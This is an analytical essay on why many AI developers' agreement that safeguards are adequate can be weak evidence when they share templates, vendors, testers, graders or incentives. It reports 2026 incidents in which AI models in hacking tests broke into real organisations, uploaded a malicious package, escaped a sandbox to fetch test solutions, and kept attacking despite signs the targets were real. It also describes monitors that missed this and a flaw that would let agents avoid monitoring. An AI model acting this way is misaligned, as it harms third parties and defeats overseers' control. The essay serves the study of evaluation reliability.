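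When developers share information, their errors can easily have a correlation of 0.5 or more. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) treats this case separately. Suppose two developers each base an estimate on 120 equally informative test results, 100 of which are the same. The correlation between their errors is then 100/120, or 0.83, and the two estimates are together worth 1.09 independent ones. Someone who sees only the two final estimates learns little more from the second, even though it draws on 20 results that the first lacks.

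Errors can also be negatively correlated, which makes agreement stronger evidence than it would be if they were independent. Barnett describes two students whose strengths complement each other so well that they never make the same mistake. Any answer they agree on must then be right. A company expert in cyberattacks and another expert in biology might come a little closer to this than two companies with the same strengths, but only for safeguards that both are competent to judge.

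The effective number is a convenient summary, but it describes errors in numerical estimates and doesn't carry over directly to verdicts of "adequate" or "inadequate". When ρ is positive, it never falls as sources are added, so it can't reproduce the common-source example, where ten approvals were worth less than three.

A single correlation can also mislead, because the correlation on inadequate safeguards matters most and can differ from the correlation on adequate ones. In the common-source example, the correlation between two developers' verdicts is 0.32 when S is inadequate but only 0.02 when it is adequate, because developers usually approve good safeguards anyway and the common source changes little. An observer who measured the correlation only on safeguards that turned out well might conclude that the developers were practically independent.

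### Copying and checking

Philosophers have argued about a more direct kind of dependence, in which one expert takes a view from another. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks whether a novice should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but even a thousand of them agreeing with him gives the novice no further evidence that he is right.

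Goldman's proof splits the likelihood ratio for two believers into two factors. Applied to developers, with A and B again for the two approvals, it is

$$\frac{P(A \mid S \text{ adequate})}{P(A \mid S \text{ inadequate})} \times \frac{P(B \mid A,\ S \text{ adequate})}{P(B \mid A,\ S \text{ inadequate})}.$$

The first factor is the ratio for the first developer alone, which is 3 in the example. The second factor is what the second developer adds. If the second developer always copies the first, both probabilities in the second factor are 1 and the overall ratio stays at 3. It also stays at 3 if the second developer copies only 80% of the time, or 40%, provided it is equally likely to copy whether or not S is adequate. Goldman calls such a believer a "non-discriminating reflector". An observer could easily mistake a company that adopts most but not all of a rival's practices for an independent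 judge, even though its choices may have nothing to do with which practices work.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's principle that non-independent opinions add nothing. He argues that the principle isn't true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that Goldman's examples don't establish it either. Coady offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers, but he thinks the principle points towards something true, and he uses the economics of information cascades to bring this out.

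In an information cascade, people decide in sequence and each can see what the earlier ones chose. Suppose developers test S one after another, and each test gives the right answer two-thirds of the time. The first two tests come out well and both companies approve, which puts the odds that S is adequate at 4 to 1. The third company's test comes out badly. That halves the odds to 2 to 1, which still favours S, so the company approves as well. The fourth company knows that the third would have approved whatever its test showed, so it learns nothing from that approval and will also approve whatever its own test shows. The same is true of every later company. Each decision is sensible, but twelve approvals may then contain only the information from the first two tests, and an observer who counts them as twelve separate judgments will greatly overestimate the evidence for S. If S is inadequate,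 those two tests will both mislead one time in nine.

Jennifer Lackey argues that dependent opinions can still add evidence. In a 2013 paper that Barnett discusses, she distinguishes between followers who parrot a source and followers who depend on it autonomously, by assessing its reliability and looking out for contrary evidence. Someone who copies an answer adds evidence if they first either check the answer or establish that the source is trustworthy. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's survey of the dispute, illustrates partial dependence with two experts who base a belief on the same new book in their field. A novice has more reason to accept the belief after hearing both experts endorse it than after hearing one, because each has the training to notice if the book is wrong.

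Goldman can accept most of this. He allows that a second opinion still counts if it is partly based on the first, so long as the second expert considered objections the first had missed and would have disagreed if those objections had held up. In terms of the formula, once the first developer has approved S, the second must be more likely to approve it if it is adequate than if it isn't. For example, suppose the second developer starts from the first one's approval and runs checks that catch half of inadequate safeguards and never reject an adequate one. The second factor is then 1/0.5, or 2, and the total is 6, compared with 3 for a pure copy and 9 for two independent judgments.

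Barnett proposes asking whether an observer could have predicted the agreement in advance. A second opinion adds nothing if it was certain to agree with the first, but it usually adds something if it might really have disagreed. This test handles Lackey's trusted source. Learning that someone has vetted the source is informative, but once an observer knows that, she learns nothing new from the copied answer. Unpredictability isn't enough, though. Barnett describes a student who copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but it is worthless to someone who has seen the neighbour's.

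Barnett also shows that people's judgments can be dependent even if the people have never been in contact. In his example, one person judges a chicken's sex by its head movements and millions of others judge by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time and nobody ever misapplies them. If the one person says "female" and the millions say "male", an onlooker should think each answer equally likely, because there are only two pieces of evidence. This is true even if each of the millions discovered their method alone. So if two AI companies ran the same test in the same way and had no other evidence, their judgments would count as only one, even if the companies had never communicated.

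The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to assume when nobody knows how the experts reached their views. In a footnote, Goldman considers the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that people should treat opinions as independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman rejects it because experts in the same field are so often influenced by the same third party. He seems right about AI developers at least, since they draw on a small research field and can read each other's policies. An observer who wants to count their approvals separately should have some reason to think that the later developers could have judged the safeguard inadequate.

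### Programs written separately

Software engineers have tested a version of the argument from agreement. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the system can be far more reliable than any one of them. Engineers had already put pairs of separately written programs into the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and into Swedish railway signals, where a disagreement triggers a safe response.

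*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

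The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 127 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence, with a test statistic of about 100 against a threshold of 2.33.

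Programs written at different universities shared failures, so the failures didn't come from one teacher or one group of friends. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification either, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. The programmers made subtle mistakes in geometry and computer arithmetic. Several programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line by looking at the angle between them. The points are on a line if the angle is 180 degrees or zero, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all of those 37 cases. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem had been hardest.

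The experiment used only short programs, of no more than about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticisms misstated what they had done.

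Agreement still had value here, because no test defeated more than eight of the 27 programs, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. But someone who assumed independence would have greatly underestimated how often programs fail together. A vote among three programs, a more affordable number, will give the wrong answer or no majority whenever two of them fail at once.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

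Eckhardt and Lee had published a model in 1985 that explains how programs can fail together even if the teams have nothing to do with each other. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. For any particular input, two teams fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

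$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the joint failure rate someone would predict by multiplying the average failure rates. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, two programs will fail together at a higher rate than the first term.

The difference can be large. Suppose that 99 inputs in 100 are easy and no program ever fails on them, and that each program independently has a 50% chance of failing on the hundredth. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs overall. Multiplying these averages gives a predicted rate of 1 input in 40,000 on which two programs fail together, but the actual rate is 1 in 400 because both programs fail only on the hard inputs.

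Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) developed a formal model of these correlated failures and concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software wouldn't do much to reduce them. Engineers also can't easily show by testing that a set of programs is free of correlated failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. To show that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, someone would have to run them billions of times. Safeguards against rare catastrophes present a similar difficulty, because developers can't test them against a catastrophe that many times.

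The same reasoning applies to developers' judgments if some inadequate safeguards are harder to recognise than others. Suppose two-thirds of inadequate safeguards have obvious flaws, and each developer approves only 5% of these. The other third have a flaw that the field doesn't yet understand, and each developer approves 80% of these. Each developer still approves 30% of inadequate safeguards overall, so one approval still has a ratio of 3. But all five developers approve an inadequate safeguard about 11% of the time, rather than the 0.24% expected if their judgments were independent, and nearly all the safeguards they approve in error have the flaw that the field doesn't understand. The ratio for five unanimous approvals is 0.59/0.109, or 5.4.

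This happens even when developers don't copy each other, share a template or act in bad faith. The first approval or two mostly rule out the obvious flaws. After that, each new approval multiplies the odds by only about 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, because the remaining doubt is about flaws that nearly every developer misses. If the ratio is 5.4, approvals from five more developers of the same kind raise it to 9.7, whereas approval from a single developer that understood the flaw and approved only 10% of the deceptive safeguards would raise it to about 49.

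A lone rejection weakens the evidence here, whereas it strengthened it in the common-source example. Four approvals out of five have a ratio of 2.4, less than half the ratio for unanimous approval, because a deceptive safeguard that each developer has a 20% chance of catching will often get exactly one rejection. An observer therefore can't tell from the count alone whether to be reassured. If the main worry is pressure or a tool that would have made every company approve, the refusal is a sign that the others were free to refuse too, but if the main worry is a flaw that most of the field can't see, the company that refused may be the only one that has seen it.

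## Common templates, advisers and tests

AI developers use many of the same templates, advisers and tests, and any of these can lead several companies to make the same mistake. By the common-source formula above, even a small chance of such a mistake limits how much evidence unanimous approval provides. Some common sources are easy to see in the published documents, but others became known only when a test went wrong.

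### The framework template

METR set out the idea of a safety framework in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), after consulting several parties. At the time, it was still a project of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. Anthropic had published the first framework a week earlier, on 19 September 2023. It said in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like all frontier developers to do the same.

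In March 2025, METR found that the nine newer safety frameworks contained most of the components of the first three, and the frameworks continued to grow more alike. The March edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted seven frameworks with conditions for halting development and ten with accountability measures. By December, eight of the same twelve companies had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had accountability measures.

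Someone who knew about METR's proposal and the Seoul pledge could have predicted much of this without reading the frameworks, so by Barnett's test that part of the agreement adds little. In *Published company policies*, METR also makes the template easy to follow by linking to example frameworks, which it calls illustrative rather than recommended, and offering support to companies that are writing their own.

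METR didn't claim the template was enough, either. It thought widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and described the policies as a first step. So even if all twelve companies had copied METR faithfully, they would have been repeating its view that frameworks are worth having, not a finding that anyone's safeguards are adequate.

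Frameworks can also come to agree through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum publishes guidance on how to write and apply frameworks, including the two-stage assessment described earlier. This guidance draws on what its members already do, and they can then cite it to support their practices. So if an auditor finds that OpenAI's framework matches the Forum's guidance, that may only show that the guidance was based on OpenAI's own practices.

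### Why organisations grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell identified three pressures that make organisations in the same field become so similar: coercion, imitation and professional norms.

Coercion comes from organisations that a company depends on, such as governments and large customers. If a law requires every large developer to publish a framework, the frameworks will look alike partly because each company's lawyers work from the same statute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example.

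DiMaggio and Powell expected companies to copy each other most when they understand a technology poorly and have ambiguous goals, which is a fair description of AI safety. The frameworks' wording shows hints of this. OpenAI's first framework graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, and Microsoft's later one uses the same four levels. Google has "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds". This is only weak evidence that one company copied another, because security analysts had long graded software vulnerabilities from low to critical. But if OpenAI and Microsoft both borrowed the scale from security analysts, they still have a common source.

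Professional norms spread through training, personal networks and hiring. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. Staff who move can spread good methods as easily as bad ones. But if a researcher designs tests for biological weapons risk at one company and then at another, both sets will probably share some gaps, even if she brings no documents with her.

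DiMaggio and Powell argued that all three pressures can make organisations alike without any evidence that the shared practice makes them more effective. But twelve companies might also have similar frameworks because they face the same problem and the framework is a sensible solution. One way to distinguish these explanations is to look for shared details that the problem doesn't explain. If two students write that Paris is the capital of France, they may simply know it, but if both misspell it "Pariss", one has probably copied.

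### Outside testers and benchmarks

Developers invite outsiders to test their models partly so that nobody has to rely on the company's own judgment. But few organisations have the necessary skills, so the same ones recur. The safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August 2026. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). The UK's AI Security Institute has tested both Anthropic's models and OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Apollo Research has tested Meta's models.

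METR and Redwood discovered several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. If METR later examined Anthropic's monitoring and found nothing wrong, that would be real evidence, because the system is different. But METR would bring the same people and methods, so it would tend to miss the same kinds of flaws at both companies.

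Some outside reviews share even more with the developer. When OpenAI prepared to release the weights of its gpt-oss model, it fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Repeating this would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. Expert reviewers might well notice a badly designed experiment, but if the experiment looked sound and still underestimated the danger, they would probably accept the underestimate.

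Using more testers wouldn't remove the problem if the whole field has the same limitations. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), AI companies and outside evaluators said the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems behave as intended. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test's specific settings. NPR also describes a power imbalance between evaluators and the companies they assess, and potential conflicts of interest.

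Benchmarks create a similar link between developers who never speak to each other. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges that any developer can run. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the challenges were broken and unsolvable. A model that solved the other 30 would score 75%, whichever company had built it. Every developer using the benchmark would underestimate its model in the same way, and they would all be reassured by their consistent results.

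### Language models as graders

Tests of an AI system can produce far more text than people can read, so developers often have another language model grade it. When two companies use different graders, how separate their checks are depends on how often the graders make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their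 companies and architectures differed, so graders from two leading developers may not be independent.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines how models grade other models. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so Goel and colleagues measured similarity after subtracting the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes had become more similar as the models became more capable.

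The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to safety grading. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but a grader that only decides between "harmful" and "harmless" has just one possible wrong answer in each case. What matters for safety grading is how often the graders fail on the same case. If two graders each miss 10% of harmful answers, both will miss 1% if their misses are independent and 5.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Neither study measured this correlation for the graders that developers actually use on dangerous capabilities, so it could be higher or lower there, but there is little reason to assume it is zero.

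### One vendor and four developers

In 2026, four developers found out that they had relied on the same faulty test environment. Irregular is a security-testing company whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). It measures how well AI models can hack, using capture-the-flag exercises in which a model has to break into simulated systems and retrieve hidden information. Developers usually switch off a model's misuse filters for these tests to see what it can do without them, so the isolation of the test environment is one of the few remaining safeguards.

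In this case the isolation failed because a misconfiguration gave the models internet access, although they had been told in their prompts that they had none. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a postmortem from August 2026, describes an exercise in which the model plays a malicious employee trying to reach a company's data. Irregular's engineers had invented the company's name without noticing that it matched a real domain. In most runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it targeted the real company.

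| Developer | What its models reached | When the company made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Systems of three organisations, plus a fourth incident found later | 30 July; the fourth in September |
| OpenAI | One website | 4 August |
| Meta | One organisation | 5 August |
| Google | Systems of three companies | 18 September |

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which ended with a model inside a real organisation's systems. In four of the six, a model attacked the company with the matching name and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last, a research model scanned roughly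 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The other cases were similar. OpenAI (2026) says its model mistook a real website for the fictional target and got in through a basic weakness. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini guessed passwords at one company and used credentials from a public repository to enter two others, but stopped when it recognised that the companies were real.

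The fault was discovered because of an unrelated incident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, which prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic found the three incidents the next day and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Irregular's chief executive later said the company had fixed the configuration within a day. But the earliest known incident dates from January, and Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR.

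This could last for half a year because the harmful runs were rare, about 1 in 23,500 of those Anthropic first reviewed, and often went wrong only after hundreds of steps. Someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. The open connection should have been much easier to find, by trying to reach a public website from inside the environment. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating the internet access paths before the tests began would have helped.

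The companies may also have misunderstood who was responsible for what. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular didn't fully share an understanding of the testing procedures and safeguards, and had different expectations of how the tests, which typically have internet access, would run. Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet.

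Before July, four leading AI companies' acceptance of Irregular's environment gave outsiders little reason to think it was secure. As far as the companies' reports show, none had confirmed for itself that the connection was closed. Each would have accepted the environment whether or not it was sealed. In Goldman's formula, the second, third and fourth acceptances each had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts was stronger evidence than all four acceptances, because its result could have differed depending on whether the environment was sealed.

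### Counting the incidents

The same caution applies to failures. Suppose four developers each ran their own test environment, with a 1% yearly chance of exposing outsiders to harm. All four would fail in the same year only once in 100 million years, so anyone who saw this happen should conclude that 1% was far too low. If all four use one vendor's environment, a single event with a 1% yearly chance can cause all four failures. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four labs independently losing control of four models would be news about what models can do, while one misconfigured environment is a matter of managing suppliers.

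An Irregular spokesperson described the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The postmortem traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's report that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The coincidence of names explains the attack on the matching company, but not the software package or the 9,000 scans. All the incidents involved an open internet connection, so they seem to share one issue if that means the connection, but not if it means the exercise with the matching name.

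Outsiders can't settle this from what Irregular has published. The postmortem gives no dates for the tests and names nobody responsible for the fixes, and one critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Irregular also wrote that it had waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly, although Google didn't confirm its three cases until 18 September. On 7 August, Irregular had declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected. Anyone who took the lack of further announcements that month as a sign that other developers were unaffected would have been wrong about Google.

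So far this suggests that four companies' incidents should count as roughly one. That is about right as evidence about test environments, but the incidents are also evidence about the models as well as the vendor. An open connection alone doesn't cause a break-in, and models from four developers went on to break into real systems once they had one.

Irregular thinks the incidents reveal nothing notable about any specific model, because most frontier models would have found the real target easy to exploit. Google doesn't regard its cases as misalignment, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Anthropic initially took a similar view, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been wrongly told that they were offline. It changed its mind in September,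 after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they had written.

In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer Anthropic models did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, with a worrying result for automated grading. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to the same mistaken conclusion as Mythos 5, that the environment was simulated.

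The four developers' models provide more evidence about how models behave than one developer's would, but less than four independent cases would, because they were given similar prompts in similar environments. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

Lawmakers can easily direct their questions at only one of the companies involved. In a letter published in August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) mentioned Irregular's misconfiguration but said the incident raised fundamental questions about Meta's own safeguards and sandboxing. That focus is reasonable because Meta chose to rely on Irregular, but three other companies had made the same choice, and even thorough reforms at Meta would not have closed the connection for them.

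### Incidents with other causes

Several AI systems attacked outside targets in 2026 for reasons unrelated to Irregular. The incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July took place in one of its own tests. OpenAI had restricted the test environment so that models could install software packages only through an internal service. The models exploited an unknown vulnerability to escape the environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to obtain the test's solutions. Nobody had left a connection open by mistake, so a better checklist for configuring tests would not have prevented the incident.

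The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and told them which simulated networks to attack, but didn't specify how they were allowed to use the internet. It then identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another lab's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's testing. The two labs' events weren't fully independent, because OpenAI's model reused an access token that the other lab's agent had left exposed.

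According to ComplexDiscovery, the cause at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, was an overly permissive allowlist (the list of outside addresses that a model may contact). METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

The incidents had at least four distinct causes: one vendor's misconfiguration, an unknown vulnerability at OpenAI, vague instructions at a government institute and a loose allowlist at Moonshot. Four causes within a few months is still a poor record for isolation as a safeguard, and stronger evidence of a general weakness than the Irregular case alone would be, even though that case involved four companies.

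The industry's response may create a new common source. Irregular is writing a white paper on best practices for running such tests, and OpenAI plans to contribute. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), official guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, already warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. That warning is relevant here because the affected models had only a prompt telling them they were offline. Good guidance would prevent many mistakes, and everyone should probably follow it. But if the white paper overlooks something, every company that follows it may overlook the same thing.

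SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes a more modest remedy. A company that buys a test should be able to find out months later whether its own runs used a configuration that turned out to be faulty. Developers could then quickly identify which judgments to withdraw, though this wouldn't make their judgments independent.

### Five oil-spill plans from one contractor

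In April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and starting an enormous oil spill. On 15 June, the House Subcommittee on Energy and Environment questioned executives from BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell about their plans for responding to such spills.

The plans were nearly identical. Edward Markey, who chaired the subcommittee, said that the covers were different colours but 90% of the content was the same. All five companies had used the same contractor, the Response Group. Four of the plans, including BP's, discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico. Three of the five gave a telephone number for an expert who had died years earlier. Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, conceded that including the walruses was an embarrassment.

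Five teams studying the Gulf separately would not all have decided to protect walruses, because none live there. The walruses in the plans show that the companies had a common source and that several of them hadn't read its work carefully. If five separate studies had all recommended floating barriers, that would have been reasonable evidence that the barriers were a good idea, but because these plans had a common source, even their sensible parts can't count as five independent recommendations.

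Some of the overlap was innocent, because the companies relied on the same spill-response organisations and so listed the same boats and equipment. But several parties handled the plans and might have caught the errors, including the Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator that approved them. BP's plan covered a spill of 250,000 barrels a day. Government scientists later estimated that the well had released about 60,000 at its peak, and BP still couldn't keep the oil off the coast.

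Anyone who read the spill plans could have found the walruses in an afternoon, whereas finding Irregular's mistake required testing a network connection or searching a very large number of transcripts. But in both cases, rival companies bought a safeguard from a specialist and would have been better off if even one of them had checked it thoroughly and told the others.

### When the common source is the best expert

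However, companies often share an adviser because it is better than anyone they employ. If METR understands dangerous capabilities better than the developers' own staff do, the developers should listen to it, and we shouldn't trust them more for ignoring it.

The reply is right. Suppose an outside expert approves 95% of adequate safeguards and 5% of inadequate ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 19, enough to raise a 50% chance of adequacy to 95%. Two developers judging independently, each with the ratio of 3 used earlier, would have a combined ratio of 9, which would raise the chance to 90%. It would take three such developers to provide stronger evidence than the expert. So when five companies defer to this expert, an observer should be fairly confident in the safeguard. But she should apply the ratio of 19 only once. Counting each company's deference as a new judgment would wrongly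 increase the ratio to about 2.5 million.

The companies' choice of the same expert is also evidence that the expert is good if each company separately examined the expert's record and might have hired someone else. If the third company hired the expert because the first two had, its choice adds much less evidence. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a startup trusted by top AI labs, but such a reputation can grow with each new client even if no client examines its record closely.

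Sharing one good vendor can also be safer on average than using several mediocre ones. Suppose a shared vendor has a 2% chance of making a serious mistake each year, while four separate vendors would each have a 5% chance. The chance of at least one serious mistake in a given year is then 2% with the shared vendor and about 19% with the separate ones. But a failure by the shared vendor affects all four developers at once, whereas the four separate vendors would all fail in the same year only about once in 160,000 years. A developer concerned mainly with its own tests should prefer the shared vendor. A government that could cope with one leak but not four at once might prefer the separate ones.

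An expert's judgment also deserves full weight only on the question the expert answered. Irregular may be as good as anyone at measuring how well a model can hack, and its clients may have been right to hire it for that. But they also relied on it to keep the models off the internet, which takes a different skill.

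## Shared incentives to understate risk

Even if developers share no templates, advisers or tests, their agreement could still be weak evidence that a safeguard is adequate. A company that calls its own safeguard inadequate may have to delay a release, answer to regulators and lose customers. If every company wants to avoid these consequences, each will probably call its safeguard adequate whether or not it is.

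### Private doubts and public statements

Suppose each developer says "adequate" with probability 0.98 when its safeguard is adequate and 0.90 when it isn't. One such statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. Five independent statements have a combined ratio of only 1.53, which raises a 50% chance of adequacy to 60%. A single admission of inadequacy is much stronger evidence, because its probability is 0.02 if the safeguard is adequate and 0.10 if it isn't. That is a ratio of 5 in favor of inadequacy, which lowers a 50% chance of adequacy to 17% and would take about 19 independent statements of "adequate" to offset.

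These figures could describe a company with fairly competent staff. Suppose the staff privately approve 90% of adequate safeguards and 50% of inadequate ones, and the company hides their doubts in four out of five cases. It then publicly approves 98% of adequate safeguards (the 90%, plus four-fifths of the other 10%) and 90% of inadequate ones. The table shows how the strength of its approval as evidence depends on the share of doubts it hides.

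| Share of private doubts hidden | Ratio for one "adequate" | Ratio for five | Chance of adequacy after five, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 18.9 | 95% |
| 50% | 1.27 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 80% | 1.09 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 1.02 | 1.1 | 53% |

An admission has a ratio of 5 in every row. When a company hides more doubts, its admissions fall by the same proportion for good and bad safeguards, so each admission is just as strong as evidence. This holds only if the company never announces a doubt it doesn't have.

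A company can hide doubts without lying. It might rerun a failed test with slightly different settings until the safeguard passes, or let the team that built the filter decide which failures count. The incentive to understate risk can also affect what staff believe. If engineers who badly want to release a model talk themselves out of their doubts, even an anonymous survey of them would be too favourable.

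Outsiders rarely know how much of its doubt a company hides, so they have to infer this from the company's interests. Economists have studied when it is safe to rely on advisers who have a stake in the outcome.

### When interested advisers reveal the truth

Many people believe that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts, since each will reveal what the other would rather keep quiet. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined this belief for information that the decision-maker can verify, so a party may withhold facts but can't get away with inventing them.

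They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed. Suppose a customer knows that a developer's filter misses 1%, 5%, 20% or 50% of dangerous requests, each equally likely, and that the developer could publish a verified figure. If every developer stayed silent, the customer would assume the average, 19%. A developer with a rate of 1% or 5% would do better to publish. The customer would then infer that a silent developer has a rate of 20% or 50%, for an average of 35%, so a developer with a rate of 20% would publish too. Only a developer with a rate of 50% would then stay silent, so the customer could work out any developer's rate without help from a rival.

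The two worst developers gain by staying silent if a naive customer keeps assuming 19%. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally enough to protect such a customer, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica put the condition, the whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, some party wants it known.

Competing developers have an incentive to reveal some truths about AI safeguards but not others. If Anthropic's filter is worse than OpenAI's, OpenAI would like people to know, and vice versa. But if every developer's filter is inadequate, perhaps no developer wants people to know. Developers also have honest reasons for silence, so a sceptical public would sometimes be wrong to assume the worst about whatever they don't publish. For example, publishing every weakness in the protection of model weights would help thieves,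 so a company's silence about such weaknesses doesn't show that its protection is poor.

Much of what developers say about adequacy is also hard to verify. When a company calls its remaining risk "acceptable", nobody can check that against a number. Economists model such statements as cheap talk, in which an expert can say anything without penalty.

Suppose a release needs between 0 and 12 months of testing, with every length equally likely. The company knows the right length but always wants one month less, and the regulator can't check. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would understate the length by a month. The regulator would learn to add the month back, the company would then subtract two, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. The regulator can trust a cruder message, though. Say the company reports only whether the right length is under or over eight months,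 and the regulator picks the middle of that range, 4 or 10 months. If the right length is exactly eight, the company wants seven, which is equally far from both. Below eight it prefers 4, and above eight it prefers 10, so it has no reason to mislead. With these numbers, any finer scale would give the company a reason to mislead.

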